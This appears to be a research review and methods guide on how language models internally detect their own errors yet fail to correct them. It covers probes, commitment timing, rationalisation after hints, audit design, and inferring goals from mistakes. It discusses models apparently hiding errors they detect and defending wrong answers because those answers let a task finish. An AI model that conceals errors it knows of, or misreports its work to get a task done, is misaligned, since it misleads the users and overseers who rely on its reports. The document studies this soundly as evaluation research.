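In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to detect falsehoods from a model's hidden states. Hadas Orgad and colleagues studied how models represent their own hallucinations in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). Later studies examine errors in particular computations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probes recovered both the digit a model was about to write and the correct digit, even when the two differed. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where a model had chosen the wrong one of about 50 candidates, compared with about 2% by chance.

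In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 100 competition mathematics problems to predict whether a reasoning trace had reached a wrong answer. The probes' AUROC on 200 new problems was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence hardly differed between wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) and right ones (4.87).

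A probe that read only the end of the first reasoning step scored 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects the error from the start and conceals it. But the activations also reflect the question, which the word classifier was apparently not given, so the probe may have detected hard problems rather than errors. To rule this out for whole traces, they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong attempts had higher error scores on average in all four standard models they checked, though only barely in Qwen2.5-14B. They don't appear to have repeated the comparison for the first step.

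In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong value. In all five model set-ups, a probe distinguished the altered conversations from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98. The probe still worked on problems, and on types of error, that were missing from its training.

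The same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Its error signal was about as strong when the model recovered as when it didn't, so a model can represent an error well and still build on it. A probe trained on the final outcome might do better.

The error signal may not reach the parts of the model that could act on it. *The Validation Gap* (2025) finds that models do arithmetic mainly in their higher layers but check it in their lower and middle layers, before the result is fully available. Adding activations from higher layers to lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors. If this is right, a model could compute 80 and still approve 96 because the check happens too early, even if it has no commitment to 96.

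Yuan and colleagues tried to use the error signal to improve answers and mostly failed. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 points. When they asked the models to revise only the wrong solutions, accuracy rose from 60% to 61% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 70% to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly all the wrong answers stayed wrong even with a reliable warning, which points more to limited ability than to motivated commitment.

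They also replaced part of the activations in a wrong trace with activations from a right one. An even blend of the two reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 0%. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. Activations from another trace contain much more than the error signal, so the blend may have just made the text incoherent. The safer conclusion is that nobody has shown that the signal affects whether the model revises.

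### Detecting rationalisation before and after the reasoning

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards each option, one at a time. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already written in the model's turn, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct.

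Suppose a model answers B without a hint. If a hint towards C makes it answer C, the response is labelled motivated. If it still answers B, the response is resistant. If the hint is towards B and the model answers B, the response is aligned. An answer already written in the model's turn caused the most motivated responses, and the tag caused the fewest. Motivated responses were more common on commonsense questions than on algebra problems.

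A motivated response and an aligned one look alike from outside, since both end in the hinted option. To make the task harder, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded responses that mentioned the hint when it was an expert or tag hint. They then trained probes at two points and compared them with GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the hint had caused the answer.

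After the reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano did, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole trace. At this early point, the probes' AUROC for separating motivated from resistant responses was between 0.65 and 0.82 across models, question sets and types of hint.

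The comparison gives the probes an advantage because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. A larger reader, or one trained on the same labels, might match the probes.

The probes may also work without detecting any influence of the hint. In aligned cases, the hinted option is by definition the one the model chooses unaided, so the model usually finds it plausible, whereas in motivated cases the model would have rejected it. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the hinted option fits the question badly. A useful baseline would be a probe given the activations for the question without the hint and the letter of the hinted option. An experimenter who only wants to know whether the hint changed one answer can also ask the question again without the hint, which is how the labels were made.

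Their sense of "motivated" is also broader than the one used here. The model gained nothing from choosing the hinted option, unlike the models that Howe and Carroll trained to prefer one kind of answer. It may have treated the expert's opinion as evidence, deferred to it, or continued from an answer already in its own turn. The probes show that activations can predict a rationalised answer before the model writes the rationalisation, but habitual commitment would produce the same result.

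### When the answer stops changing

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure commitment from the model's own probabilities, so their definition doesn't depend on a trained probe. For a yes/no question, they stop at each token before the answer appears and calculate how likely the model would be to write each answer next:

δₜ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

P(yes) is the total probability of the exact phrases that count as yes, such as "Verdict: yes". A positive δ means that yes is ahead. The commitment time is the earliest token at which three conditions hold:

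- the leading answer is the one the model eventually gives
- δ is at least 2 in size, which means the leader has at least 88% of the probability
- the lead doesn't change again before the answer appears

If the two answers had probabilities of 0.56 and 0.14, δ would be log 4 ≈ 1.39, which is below the threshold. The lead time is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the answer.

They mainly tested Qwen3-4B on whether the sum of four numbers is even and whether one sum is larger than another. The model had to fill in a short template that ended with its verdict. They later repeated the experiment with stricter templates.

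| Task | Mean lead time in tokens, main run | Mean lead time, stricter run |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" as the answer | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 31.1 | 13.7 |

In the main run, the verdict appeared after 37 to 54 tokens on average. Part of the lead time comes from the template, because the model has to write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, and once it has written "even", the verdict "yes" is effectively settled. If the stricter templates kept that line, a lead of three or four tokens is roughly the distance from "even" to "yes". The longer leads in the main run are better evidence that the model settles on an answer before writing it in any form.

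The model can also commit early to a wrong answer. It got 10 of the 64 comparisons of sums wrong, and in 8 of those it committed to the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before writing it. For the 54 right answers with a commitment time, the average was 32.9 tokens. The leading answer switched an average of 5.5 times before the wrong answers and 0.7 times before the right ones. In this small sample, the model settled on right answers earlier and with fewer switches, so early commitment alone does not indicate a fault.

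It is not a sign of a motive either. The model committed to wrong verdicts even though the task gave it no reason to prefer one over the other. A motive would be more likely if reversing the stakes attached to each conclusion changed which answer the model committed to, or how early.

The commitment time can be calculated only after the answer is known. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that used only the text so far and stopped once δ had been large and stable for three tokens. On the even-or-odd tasks, it predicted the final verdict only 51% to 52% of the time. Rules tuned on other runs did much better, with 90% to 100% accuracy in the stricter experiment. So an experimenter can't treat an early lead as settled without first checking how often such leads reverse.

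### Predicting failure from token probabilities

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, asked how much of a reasoning trace is needed to predict that its answer will be wrong. They trained a classifier to predict failure using only token probabilities, including measures of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens and how far the top choice is ahead of the second. They used each measure's mean and maximum over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, or over the whole trace.

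They call a failure committed if an early window predicts it better than the whole trace, and persistent if the whole trace predicts it best. Their explanation is that a committed model has already settled on a wrong approach, so later tokens add only noise. They classed 14 of 23 combinations of model and question set as committed, with the most predictive window between 128 and 1,024 tokens, and the other 9 as persistent. Gemma4-31B's failures on coding problems were easiest to predict from the first 256 tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B's failures on competition mathematics were easiest to predict from the whole trace.

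The advantage of the early window was small. Thoria and colleagues measured prediction with the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the failure rate for random guessing. The early window improved this area by 0.013 on average across the committed combinations. In at least 9 of the 14, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero. Choosing the best of several windows also makes a chance improvement more likely.

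They report that the early window did better in all 14 committed combinations (p = 0.00006), but that test is circular, because they classified a combination as committed only if its early window did better. The classifier may also be detecting question difficulty, as a model could be unsure from its first sentence on a hard problem and then get it wrong. A question-only baseline would help to separate this from committing early to a line of reasoning.

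The window describes a whole set of questions, so it can't show when or why the model settled on 76 in a particular trace. It is mainly useful as a warning about repeated sampling. If a model takes the same wrong path every time, its answers will agree, and that agreement will look like confidence.

### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation for why models correct other people's errors more often than their own. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state h and ask whether it grows as the model writes. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how one token changes the disturbance, and the product of these matrices, F, describes how a whole text changes it. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue.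 If F is applied repeatedly, all disturbances eventually die out when ρ is below 1, and some grow when ρ is above 1.

Their main theorem is that a blind spot exists if and only if ρ is at least 1. The proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance that travels through F and a user's error as a fixed token in the prompt. But Tsui's experiments used fixed tokens written by the experimenter for both versions of the error, so this distinction doesn't apply to the results the proof is supposed to explain.

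According to their second theorem, a marker such as "Wait" triggers correction if and only if its effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any marker should work. When ρ is below 1, their first theorem implies there is no blind spot to remove. In proving the second theorem, they also derive the condition that κ must be below the threshold, then reverse the inequality without a valid argument.

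Separately from the proofs, they estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two models fine-tuned on example answers, with blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two models trained with reinforcement learning, they report 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. The pattern fits the theory, but any other difference between the two kinds of training could also explain it.

Some of the figures also conflict. The four models' blind spots average 35.7%, yet Petrova and Vejsiu give 64.5% for the same models without any intervention, which is Tsui's average for 14 models. Their figure of 6.9% after "Wait" equals 64.5% reduced by Tsui's 89.3%. Neither figure looks like an independent measurement, so the account is at most a hypothesis to test. Even if correct, it would explain the blind spot as a habit of the generating process and give no evidence of a motive.

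### When a probe finds nothing

If a linear probe finds no error signal, the model may still be able to detect the error, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't read. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, non-linear probes usually did better than linear ones, especially before the reasoning began.

The probe may also be reading the wrong direction in the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues trained linear readouts to estimate δ from Qwen3-4B's activations. Within one prompt format, the estimates correlated at about 0.95 with the true values. When they trained the readouts on other formats and tested them on the reworded prompt, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The model still encoded the information, but differently.

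Probe results also depend on which token is probed. When Qwen-3-8B received an expert's hint, a probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% chance rate in the middle, and 95% near the end. The hint stayed in the conversation throughout, so the model could return to it even when the probe could no longer detect it in the current token's activations.

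The experimenter can reduce these risks with a positive control, which tests whether the probe detects errors that the model reliably catches in isolation, using the same prompt format and the same point in the reply. If the probe misses those errors, the lack of a signal for 76 is uninformative. If it detects them but gives no signal for 76, that is some evidence that the model isn't representing the error at that point, though the model may still be able to find the error when asked.

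A working probe could also sharpen the test of conclusion stakes. The experimenter would give the agent the same faulty solution with the threshold above 70 and below 70, then compare the error signals. If the signal is equally strong in both versions but the agent corrects 76 only when 76 keeps it from finishing, the preference probably affects what the agent does about the error. If the signal is weaker when 76 helps it finish, the preference may already affect how the model processes the solution. The threshold sentence could shift the activations by itself, so the comparison also needs correct solutions under both thresholds.

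## Combining the tests into a verdict

An experimenter should run the tests in order on the errors the model failed to correct, because the result of each test determines which errors to include in the next. The outcome is a count of the errors in each group and a list of the explanations that remain possible for that group.

### Sorting 200 kept errors

In an invented example, a model keeps 200 wrong solutions after a neutral request to check its work. The experimenter shows it each solution in a new conversation, and it misses 130 of the errors and detects 70. The experimenter then presents those 70 solutions as another person's work, and the model corrects 45. It keeps the other 25 whether they are presented as its own work or someone else's.

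| Result | Errors | Explanations still standing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in isolation | 130 | Limited ability or, less likely, a goal that makes the model defend the claim even in a new conversation |
| Detected in isolation, corrected as someone else's | 45 | A habit tied to the role label, or a goal of protecting the model's own record |
| Detected in isolation, kept under both attributions | 25 | A habit of following any earlier text, a goal that the conclusion serves, or something in the original conversation, such as its length, that hides the error |

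The experimenter should also rerun the original conversation unchanged, because the model may have kept some of the 200 errors by chance. If it corrects 10% of the 70 on a plain rerun, attribution isn't needed to explain about 7 of the 45 corrections. Chen and colleagues saw such drift when they repeated their baseline audit on the same 30 tasks. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 9 errors instead of 5, even at temperature 0.

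The experimenter can't sort single errors any further than this. The next step is to reverse the conclusion stakes. Suppose the model corrects 4 of the 25 errors when its wrong answer finishes the task and 11 when its wrong answer prevents it from finishing. The stakes then account for about 7 corrections, but the experimenter can't tell which 7, because the model might have corrected some of the 11 on another run under either stakes condition.

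Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, show how unstable single verdicts can be. They asked models for engineering calculations on physically impossible designs. In a retest on 18 designs, the number of rejections hardly changed (9, then 8), but the verdict was the same on only 11, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

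About 40 runs under each threshold would be enough to detect a 28-point difference on one error, but they wouldn't show its cause, since a model can react to incidental wording in that problem. A motive should push revisions in the same direction across many unrelated errors, so the evidence for it is a difference in revision rates across a group of errors. In the invented audit, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 4 to 52 points. The same rates on all 70 detectable errors would narrow it to 14 to 42 points, so the experimenter should use all 70.

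### Correcting for luck

A model that can't detect an error may still object to it by chance. If it does so 5% of the time, the 130 misses imply about 137 undetectable errors, because 95% of 137 is 130. The other 7 are among the 70 that the model seemed to detect. The model would rarely correct these under the other attribution either, so nearly all of them end up among the 25. The true size of that group is closer to 18, so an experimenter who skipped this adjustment would overstate the size of the most interesting group by more than a third.

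The experimenter can estimate the 5% from the model's false-alarm rate, since an error that the model can't see should look to it like a correct solution. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for models that grade answers, and it applies here too:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of errors that the model caught (0.35), q₀ is its chance of missing an undetectable error (0.95), q₁ is its chance of catching a detectable one, and θ is the true share of detectable errors. If q₁ is 1, θ is 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.316, or about 63 errors. If q₁ is 0.9, θ is 0.30/0.85 ≈ 0.353, or about 71 errors. This is slightly above p because the model missed slightly more detectable errors than it caught undetectable ones by chance.

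With q₁ fixed at 1 and the false-alarm rate measured on 100 correct solutions, the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for θ runs from about 23% to 39%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is small. If a model catches 70% of detectable errors and objects to 40% of everything else, the denominator is 0.3, which more than triples the sampling error.

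Asking the model twice and counting only the errors it catches both times reduces the expected number of lucky catches from 7 to about 0.3. But this rule also discards 19% of the errors that the model catches 90% of the time. Asking ten times and requiring eight catches discards only 7% of those errors and makes lucky catches negligible.

These figures assume that each run is an independent draw. If a solution contains an error the model can't detect but is oddly worded, the model may object every time because of the wording. The experimenter can find such cases by checking whether the objection names the faulty step.

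### How the verdict goes wrong

If the errors are too easy or too hard, every condition gives nearly the same rate, which hides any difference between them. A baseline close to 0% or 100% is a sign of this problem. Sadi and colleagues ran into both extremes in a separate experiment that compared attention models with state-space models. They planted a false statement in a text and counted how often each model repeated it. In a pilot with familiar facts and short texts, the two largest models both repeated the false statement on all 72 items. With harder facts and some longer texts, the attention model repeated it on 650 of 666 items and the state-space model on 566. On 200 questions about rare facts, each of these two models answered only 3 correctly, so that comparison could show little.

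*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) places a model's ability and an item's difficulty on the same scale, so an experimenter can pick items near the model's limit. An audit of commitment needs slightly different items, namely errors that the model reliably catches in isolation but only sometimes catches in the original conversation.

If an isolated question is worded differently from the original, a model can do better on it even when it has no commitment to its original answer. When Yang and Wang asked Claude Opus 5 for a full set of results on a first set of 20 beams loaded beyond the point of collapse, it rejected only 1, though it had calculated the physical limits accurately in all ten separate questions. On a later set of new designs, it still accepted some impossible ones in full answers. When they asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected every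 impossible design and raised no false alarms.

Yang and Wang put every request in a fresh call, so Opus 5 had no earlier conclusion to protect, and the form of the request made the difference. An experimenter who used the yes/no question as the isolated test might wrongly conclude that the model could recognize the problem but was committed to its answer. To detect this error, the experimenter can repeat the original request word for word in a new conversation and compare the answer with the one to the isolated question. Sadi and colleagues reworded their isolated question because the original wording would have reproduced the original answer at temperature 0. Raising the temperature avoids that without changing the words.

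Even small rewordings change the results. Chen and colleagues tried five versions of their instruction to audit the reasoning. Depending on the version, Qwen2.5-72B flagged between 3 and 10 of 30 errors in the baseline, and the gain from the memory label ranged from 7 to 53 points.

A common mistake is to change the speaker and the wording together, because people naturally phrase a user's claim differently from a model's. The mistake is present when the prompts differ in more than the source. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) uses a stricter control, keeping six identical lines that state a wrong answer and changing only a short clause that attributes them to a person, a database, an expert or a random string. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models respond to false answers, names the same false answer in all four cells of a 2 × 2 design and varies two factors separately.

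One wording of each kind isn't enough either. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) varies who states a wrong answer, how confidently they state it, and where it appears in the prompt. The effects were in the same direction but smaller with a second, independently written set of prompts.

A failure can also have several causes. Suppose a model corrects an error in 5% of runs in the original conversation, 10% when the role label attributes the error to someone else, 10% when the stakes are reversed, and 60% when both change. Either the role label or the stakes alone is enough to prevent most corrections, so removing one hardly helps. An experimenter who changed one thing at a time would conclude that neither mattered and attribute the error to a general habit. Only a condition that changes both would reveal the combination.

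Scoring that counts only explicit objections can miss errors that a model corrects without comment, and can even rank the labels in the opposite order to final-answer accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever flagged the wrong claim under the calculator label but gave the right final answer in 87% of tasks. Under the memory label, it flagged most of the errors but was right in only 57% of tasks. That drop from the 70% baseline could be chance, but Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that states a replacement value sometimes commits to a wrong one.

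Conversely, among 74 impossible designs that three models accepted, Yang and Wang found 27 replies that stated or printed the violation and still reported the problem as "solved". *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), which examines how models handle corrections in dialogue, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it acted on them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less often.

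All of these mistakes are harder to see when samples are small. With 30 errors per condition and rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions extends about 25 percentage points either way. A study with many conditions will produce some large differences by chance, and these will change in a rerun.

### A published case: search agents that keep their own errors

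In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026), Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly studied models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 questions that each require several documents. Four open-weight models first answered without documents, and the researchers later presented each wrong answer as a claim to the model that gave it.

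In the main experiment, the models had no search tool. Pagadala and colleagues gave them no passages, passages on the topic that lacked the answer, passages from relevant documents that lacked it, or passages that contained it. The conversation held either no earlier answer or one of three statements of the wrong answer c:

- the model's own turn: "My best guess is c, but I'm not sure."
- the model's own turn: "The answer is c."
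- the user's message: "I'm certain the answer is c. Please confirm it."

The experiment covered 709 questions and 26,665 combinations of model, question and condition. The table shows the results when the passages contained the answer. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, relative to the same passages with no earlier answer.

| Model | Change after "The answer is c" | Repeated c | Change after the user insisted | Repeated c |
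|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | 2.1% | −3.5 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | 0.6% | −2.4 | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | 3.0% | −12.6 | 4.7% |
| Nemotron | −16.1 | 27.5% | −32.9 | 49.1% |

Three of the models dropped their own confident answer almost every time they were given the evidence, so most of their errors came from missing information. Nemotron kept its earlier answer more often. It answered 383 of 523 questions correctly from the passages alone, but on 82 of those it went back to its earlier answer when that answer was in the conversation. The passages were identical, so the earlier answer made the difference. Some of the 82 reversals will be sampling noise, because each question got only one response per condition. But Nemotron lost 102 correct answers overall and gained 18, which suggests that noise explains only a small part of the reversals.

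The larger drop after the user insisted doesn't show that Nemotron trusts users more than itself because, as Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge, the user's version changes the speaker, the wording and the request to confirm. The request could also explain much of the result for gpt-oss. Of the 468 questions it answered correctly without the claim, it abstained on 34 after the user insisted and repeated c on only 19. A model that declines to confirm a claim may count as abstaining even if it could still give the right answer.

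A smaller comparison with search tools controlled for wording. Without that control, the models repeated the wrong answer 7 points more often when the user stated it than when the model did. When the user's message contained exactly the hedged sentence from the model's turn, the average difference was zero, with an interval from −6 to 6. That average combines a 7-point rise for Qwen3.5 and a 7-point fall for Nemotron, on 100 questions each. Wording may therefore explain the whole gap, or the speaker may matter in opposite ways for the two models.

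The missing condition is a user message that says "The answer is c", with the same passages and the same request for a final answer. Nemotron's accuracy was 57.2% after its own confident claim and 40.3% after the user's insistence. If accuracy in the new condition were about 57%, the speaker would make no difference and the insistent wording would explain the further drop. If it were about 40%, the speaker would explain that drop. If it stayed near the 73.2% that Nemotron reached with no earlier answer, the model would be committed specifically to text labelled as its own. Another condition could remove "Please confirm it" from the insistent message to separate the effect of the user's certainty from that of the request.

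The experiments with search tools also show that different causes can leave an error uncorrected. When Nemotron's wrong answer was in the conversation, its search results included the page with the correct answer in 31% of episodes, and it opened a decisive source in 8%, so in most episodes it never had the evidence to correct itself. Even when Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage into the conversation, Nemotron searched until its 20-round limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 episodes, with and without the earlier claim. An experimenter who counted only corrected answers would mistake these episodes for ones where the model kept its conclusion.

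Each of these cells has only 25 or 26 questions. Nemotron repeated its wrong answer in 0 of 25 unaided episodes in one set-up and in 21 of 100 in another, which used different questions and settings.

Scoring errors also distorted results. In a test with a small model, the scoring software marked 154 of 400 answers correct without a wrong hint and 0 of 400 with one. All 800 were correct, but the software rejected answers that ended with a source marker, which the model added more often after a hint.

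### How to state the result

A claim about an uncorrected error should name the model, the item pool, the controls the experimenter ran and the explanations that have not been ruled out. The table gives these details for the invented audit and for Nemotron when the passages contained the answer.

| Part of the claim | Invented audit | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version, temperature, reasoning on or off, runs per error | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, temperature 0.7, one response per condition |
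| Item pool | 200 natural errors that the model kept after a neutral request to check | 523 questions that the model had answered wrongly without documents |
| Ability | Caught 70 in isolation, about 63 after the correction for luck | Answered 383 correctly from the same passages without the earlier answer |
| Attribution | Corrected 45 of the 70 as someone else's, with identical wording | Not separated from wording |
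| Conclusion stakes | Corrected 28 points more of the 25 when the error blocked the task (interval 4 to 52) | Not tested |
| Still standing | A motive for some of the 25, if the threshold didn't change the model's beliefs; habit for the rest; habit or self-protection for the 45 | Habit tied to the model's own turn, habit of following any earlier text, or a motive |

The same parts fit into a sentence that an experimenter can complete:

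> On [item pool], [model and settings] kept [number] errors that it detected in isolation in at least [number] of [number] runs, with a false-alarm rate of [rate]. [Controls] make [explanations] unlikely, but [other explanations] remain possible.

For Nemotron, the claim would be that it returned to its earlier wrong answer on 82 of 383 questions that it had once answered correctly from the same passages. Missing evidence is unlikely to have caused most of these reversals, but habitual and motivated commitment both remain possible.

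## What a failure to revise shows about goals

Researchers often infer an AI system's goals from its reasoning, by asking which goal would lead a sensible reasoner to the same conclusion. This method assumes that the system reasons well. A system that reasons badly will also defend conclusions that serve none of its goals. If it defends a stock figure of 76 through several rounds of checking, the figure may seem especially likely to serve one of its goals, but the system may just be reasoning badly. An observer therefore has to judge how well the system reasons before inferring a goal from its mistakes.

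### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't settle its goals. They wrote about inferring what humans want, but the mathematics covers any agent. The policy π lists what the agent does in every situation. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value, and stands for what the agent wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and stands for how the agent reasons, including its biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

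p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. An observer can therefore attribute any goal to the agent by choosing a suitable account of how it reasons.

Watching an agent in more environments can narrow down its goals if the agent plans perfectly, but not if the quality of its planning is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so there is no behaviour left to observe, and every reward function is still consistent with that policy.

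Most of these explanations are absurd, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute π from them, so no explanation can be much shorter than π itself. But some absurd explanations are barely longer than π:

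- The agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs π regardless.
- The agent wants exactly what it does. R is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other action, and the agent plans perfectly.
- The agent wants the opposite of what it does, and its planner always picks the worst option by the agent's own standards.

Simplicity also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from one in which every preference is reversed and the agent acts against its preferences, because the reversal adds only a few symbols to the program.

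Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to describe each human bias in numerical detail, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of their argument is weaker, because a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one if the behaviour really does come from a mind of that kind. Even then, it would be only slightly shorter than the absurd ones, and the choice of programming language can change program length by more than that.

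They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. The observer can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about one another's motives.

### Three readings of a defended answer

Applied to a language model that goes on defending 76, the result leaves at least three readings.

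| What the model wants | How it reasons | Why it defends 76 |
|---|---|---|
| The task finished, which takes a stock above 70 | Well | 76 finishes the task |
| The right count | Poorly, at least on this step | It doesn't see that 5 × 16 is 80 |
| Nothing | It continues the text in the likeliest way | 76 is already in the conversation |

The tests in the earlier sections don't remove this ambiguity by themselves. Suppose the model rejects 76 in isolation, keeps it when a stock above 70 finishes the task, and drops it when a stock below 70 finishes it. A model that wants the task finished would behave this way. So would a model that wants the right count, if the sentence about the threshold makes a stock above 70 seem likelier to it, and so would a model that wants nothing, if that sentence makes a number above 70 the likelier continuation. Each test reveals a little more of π, but Armstrong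 and Mindermann's result holds even when all of π is known.

The tests are still useful because they can refute an explanation that someone states in advance. A model that can't multiply 5 by 16 should keep answering 76 under both thresholds and in isolation. If it doesn't, a defender of the limited-ability explanation can add that the threshold confuses the model, but must give up the claim that the model can't multiply 5 by 16. Simplicity doesn't rule out this amended explanation, so rejecting it requires an assumption about how the model reasons.

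### Does ability carry over between conversations?

Most of the tests rely on the assumption that an ability the model shows in isolation is also available to it in the original conversation. If the model rejects 5 × 16 = 96 when asked about it alone, the tests treat its silence in the original conversation as a failure to use that ability. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it restricts the planner.

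There are good reasons to doubt it. An isolated question shows the model what to check, and the form of a request can matter even when the model has no earlier answer to protect, as it did with Claude Opus 5 and the impossible designs. On this view, detecting the error in reply to one prompt doesn't show that the model can detect it in reply to others.

A long conversation might also weaken the ability itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They sampled many responses from each model to the same graduate-level science questions and split the responses to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer responses were about as accurate as the shorter ones, though their errors were less consistent with one another. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much by itself. But the models had no earlier wrong answer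 in the conversation to correct, so the comparison only partly addresses the concern about long conversations.

The assumption is easier to defend in a weaker form, and the reversal test requires only that the model have the same ability whichever conclusion the stakes favour. Reversing the conclusion stakes does not change the length of the conversation, the role labels or the earlier answer, so if any of these weakens the ability, it does so under both thresholds. An experimenter can partly check the weaker assumption by comparing the model's stock estimates under the two thresholds and by planting, in the same conversation, errors that have no bearing on the threshold.

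If a model caught the errors that worked against its goals and missed the others across many unrelated tasks, calling those misses a limitation would be misleading, even if someone insisted that the model's ability varies with the stakes. A bank clerk who finds every mistake that costs the bank money and misses every mistake that costs customers money could be described as unable to see the second kind. But this inability follows the bank's interests so closely that better training in arithmetic wouldn't cure it.

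The clerk may not notice those mistakes. Kunda's subjects didn't notice that their search for evidence was biased, and a preference could make a model overlook an error in the same way. The model would then have a limitation caused by its goal, which still counts as motivated commitment.

### Inferring goals from mistakes

An observer can infer an agent's goal and its weaknesses together by modeling how it reasons badly, rather than assuming it reasons well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. One of its examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that treats every cigarette as a free and informed choice will predict the smoking well but get the person's wishes wrong.

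Their agents choose actions with a probability that rises with expected value:

P(action a) ∝ exp(α · EU(a))

Here EU(a) is the value the agent expects from a, and α determines how reliably it takes the best option. Some agents also discount the future, multiplying the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and d in days, such an agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is 55. It prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since 110/32 is more than 100/31, but once the 30 days have passed it switches to the $100.

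In one simulation, an agent could eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop, and the route to the café might lead past the shop. Over three trips, it ate doughnuts twice. A program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program, which considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting, gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. People reason in a similar way to the second program. Participants who had seen the agent choose the café twice, and then saw it set out for the café but stop for doughnuts, rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation.

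*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to agents that fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. Its simulated agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. In one puzzle, the agent has to collect keys to reach one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. An agent that uses its first key too early may never reach the blue gem, but the paper's program can still infer from its moves that it was heading there, because its model of the agent allows for such mistakes. On ten recorded routes, the program's guesses correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human observers, against 0.51 for a method that treated mistakes as random noise in the agent's actions.

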